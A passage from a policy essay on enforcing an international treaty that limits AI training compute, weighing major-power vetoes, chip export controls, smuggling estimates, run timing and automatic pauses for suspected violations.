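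An inspector who wrongly vetoes a training run deprives people of a useful model, while a government that wrongly vetoes a penalty lets a forbidden run continue. If the drafters are right about superintelligence, the second is far worse, so it makes sense to allow vetoes of training runs but not of penalties.

But inspectors could also refuse permission in order to hold back a commercial rival. The United States and China can deter each other from this, because each can refuse the other's projects in return. A company in India or France has no such protection, because the two powers don't need approval from an Indian or French inspector.

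A veto over permissions also restrains only a state that asks for permission. In the invented case, the accused state started the run without asking. It would need permission to get more hardware, because the agreement's technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, normally with 14 days' notice. That requirement would not affect the 100,000 chips already running.

The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities in a run that it has allowed. It needs no vote beforehand, but each council member can veto its decisions, so the United States or China could apparently lift an order against itself. By contrast, a party that discovers a run above the limit must halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. A veto is little use there, because blocking a refusal does not produce an approval. Drafters can therefore weaken an accused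 state's veto by requiring approval for an activity instead of giving officials the power to forbid it.

### Whether the major powers need a veto

The case for a veto is that an AI treaty needs both the United States and China, and that neither will join a body where others can outvote it on a vital interest.

There is good evidence that the treaty needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The Institute for Progress finds that leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones, although it estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training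 as China.

The United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without a veto over challenge inspections, and the World Trade Organization without a veto over retaliation, so the claim that neither will join a treaty without a veto is too broad. But the penalties in those bodies were bearable, and the United States later disabled the WTO's Appellate Body.

Protection from expulsion is not enough to attract the United States or China either. Neither has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, even though its members cannot expel a party, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists.

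A major power's demand for a veto probably depends on what the body could do to it. An order to surrender data centres, or authority for others to bomb them, is much more threatening than an inspection or an adverse finding. The argument for a veto is therefore strong for force and the confiscation of hardware, but weaker for inspections.

A major power will also insist more firmly on a veto if the treaty is harder to leave. Both superintelligence drafts require a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the United States has 72 per cent of that, leaving would mean giving up most of its roughly 12 million H100-equivalents.

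Opponents of a veto reply that the treaty would then bind only weaker states. If the United States or China were accused, it would block its own punishment, and the other would have restrained itself for nothing.

An accused power would almost certainly use its veto. But if it did so after inspectors had reported a violation, everyone would see that it did not intend to stop, and the other power would be unlikely to keep complying with the treaty. The other power might not be legally required to comply, because Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party suspend a treaty after a breach this serious, normally with three months' notice.

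Abolishing the veto would also achieve less than its opponents tend to expect. If 14 members ordered the United States or China to shut down a data centre, they would still have no safe way to enforce the order. The Baruch Plan would have faced the same problem. Abolition would achieve more at the earlier stages, when a majority could send inspectors to an undeclared site, establish the facts and call for common sanctions before either power had to consider using force.

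### Chip controls, market access and the threat of withdrawal

If a veto blocks a collective penalty, other states can still pressure the accused state directly. Their best option is to restrict its supply of AI chips, which works mainly against China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions. It expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

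Export controls affect future deliveries, so they would not interrupt the run in the invented case. Smuggling also weakens them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the country's total. The estimates draw partly on journalists' interviews, sales contracts and photographs of smuggled chips. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

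Cloud services are easier to cut off, because the companies that own the machines could end access within hours. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese customers have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad, or 22 per cent of the computing power available to them. But a government planning a forbidden run would be very unlikely to use a foreign company's computers.

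Chip controls do more to slow a violation than to stop it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Chinese chips and has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run would take about 14 times as long at Horinger as at Colossus 2, which would give inspectors more time to notice it and a council more time to vote.

The United States has also used up some of this pressure by already restricting sales. Since January 2026 it has considered licences for certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, on conditions such as independent testing. It can threaten to withdraw any permission China already has, but it could not make that threat against a state that was already completely cut off.

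No comparable pressure exists against the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan could in theory stop supplying American companies, but it depends on the United States for its security. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronic products need, and it restricted their export during the 2025 trade dispute. New restrictions could hurt American industry, but too slowly to affect a training run already under way.

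Other countries could also close their markets. This would cost American AI companies more than Chinese ones, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But customers would lose services they rely on. India and others resisted blacklisting Russia at the Financial Action Task Force largely because of the cost to themselves, and most economies depend much more on the United States and China than India does on Russia.

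The other power can threaten to withdraw and resume its own training unless the accused state stops, and it needs no help from third countries to do so. This threat should deter a state that cheats for a modest advantage and would rather both sides held back than both raced, but it will not deter a government that expects one successful run to put it permanently ahead. The threat is also hard to believe from a government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, because resuming the race would endanger its own people too.

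These measures could increase the penalty for a violation, but they do not replace a collective vote. They leave the accuser to judge the evidence, and they affect China much more than the United States. China would therefore have good reason to reject a treaty that relied on them.

### Runs that finish before the vote

A forbidden training run can finish before most international bodies could call a meeting. If the hypothetical data centre ran its 100,000 chips at half speed, a training run would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours, ten times the limit in a little over two days, and a hundred times the limit in about 23 days.

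The Scher agreement gives the accused state five days to explain itself. If the accuser complains on day ten, that period ends on day 15, which leaves the council eight days to find a violation and persuade the state to stop. A run of ten times the limit would finish before the explanation was due. The Council of Europe took 20 days to expel Russia. The African Union has suspended members within a day, but this followed coups, which nobody has to investigate.

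The available time will shrink if training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the 23-day run would take less than a day. Partly for this reason, their agreement would ban most of the research behind the trend.

Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would give the other members much more warning time, because Scher and colleagues say a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips under supervision because people also use them to run today's AI systems, but they accept that this shortens the warning time.

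A late penalty achieves little, because a trained model is a set of files that a government can copy and hide. Inspectors looking for illegally produced plutonium are at least searching for a limited quantity of material, but they could never be sure they had found every copy of a model.

Expelling the violator at that point would remove the inspectors who discovered the run, and the state could then begin another run with no inspector in the building. Other states can measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic from outside, but these measurements give only clues about what the chips are doing.

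### Stopping first and deciding later

If inspectors reported a run above the limit, an automatic interim measure would require the accused state to pause it at once. The council would decide afterwards whether the run could continue.

Such a rule needs a trigger that leaves little room for argument. A limit on computing power is suitable because inspectors can count chips and hours. A limit on dangerous capabilities is much less suitable because, as Scholefield and colleagues report, researchers cannot yet design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. The computing limits in the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so members would have to agree on a number before any case arose.

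A major power could tolerate the cost of a false alarm. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s are worth about $3.1 billion. If the owner writes them off over four years, a 30-day pause wastes about $64 million, not counting any losses from the delay itself. That is still large enough that a rival could use accusations as harassment, so inspectors rather than governments should decide whether the trigger has been met.

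The effect of a veto also depends on how a pause ends. If the pause lapses after 30 days unless the council renews it, an accused state with a veto can block the renewal and wait. If it lasts until the council lifts it, an accuser with a veto can keep it in force indefinitely. The members could avoid both problems by letting the pause end when inspectors certify that the run complies with the treaty.

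Even an automatic pause is only a legal obligation. Inspectors at the site can report that the chips are still running, but they cannot switch them off unless the members have built locks into the hardware. The rule would still prevent the accused state from claiming it was free to continue while the council deliberated.

If the state ignores the pause, the members could take away its benefits in stages while keeping it under inspection. The test ban treaty similarly protects a party's membership but lets the members restrict or suspend its rights, such as access to data from the treaty's monitoring network. An AI body could first take away the state's vote, then its right to approve other countries' training runs, and finally its supply of new chips. Cutting off chips could be the easiest step to impose, because chip transfers already need approval and officials would only have to withhold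 it.

However, taking away a major power's inspectors would be risky, because that country would lose its assurance that its rival was complying and might conclude that it should start training too. Taking away its vote or chip supply would be safer.

Some obligations would also have to continue after the state left or the members expelled it. Under Article XV of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI systems afterwards. The article does not provide for inspections after that, apparently because the state should have no large clusters left to inspect. Members could put the duty to accept inspectors in a separate agreement, as states did for nuclear safeguards, so that it would still apply after a state left.

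Such an agreement would give the other members a legal claim to enter American or Chinese data centres, but they would still need the host government to let them in. North Korea expelled inspectors despite having such an agreement.
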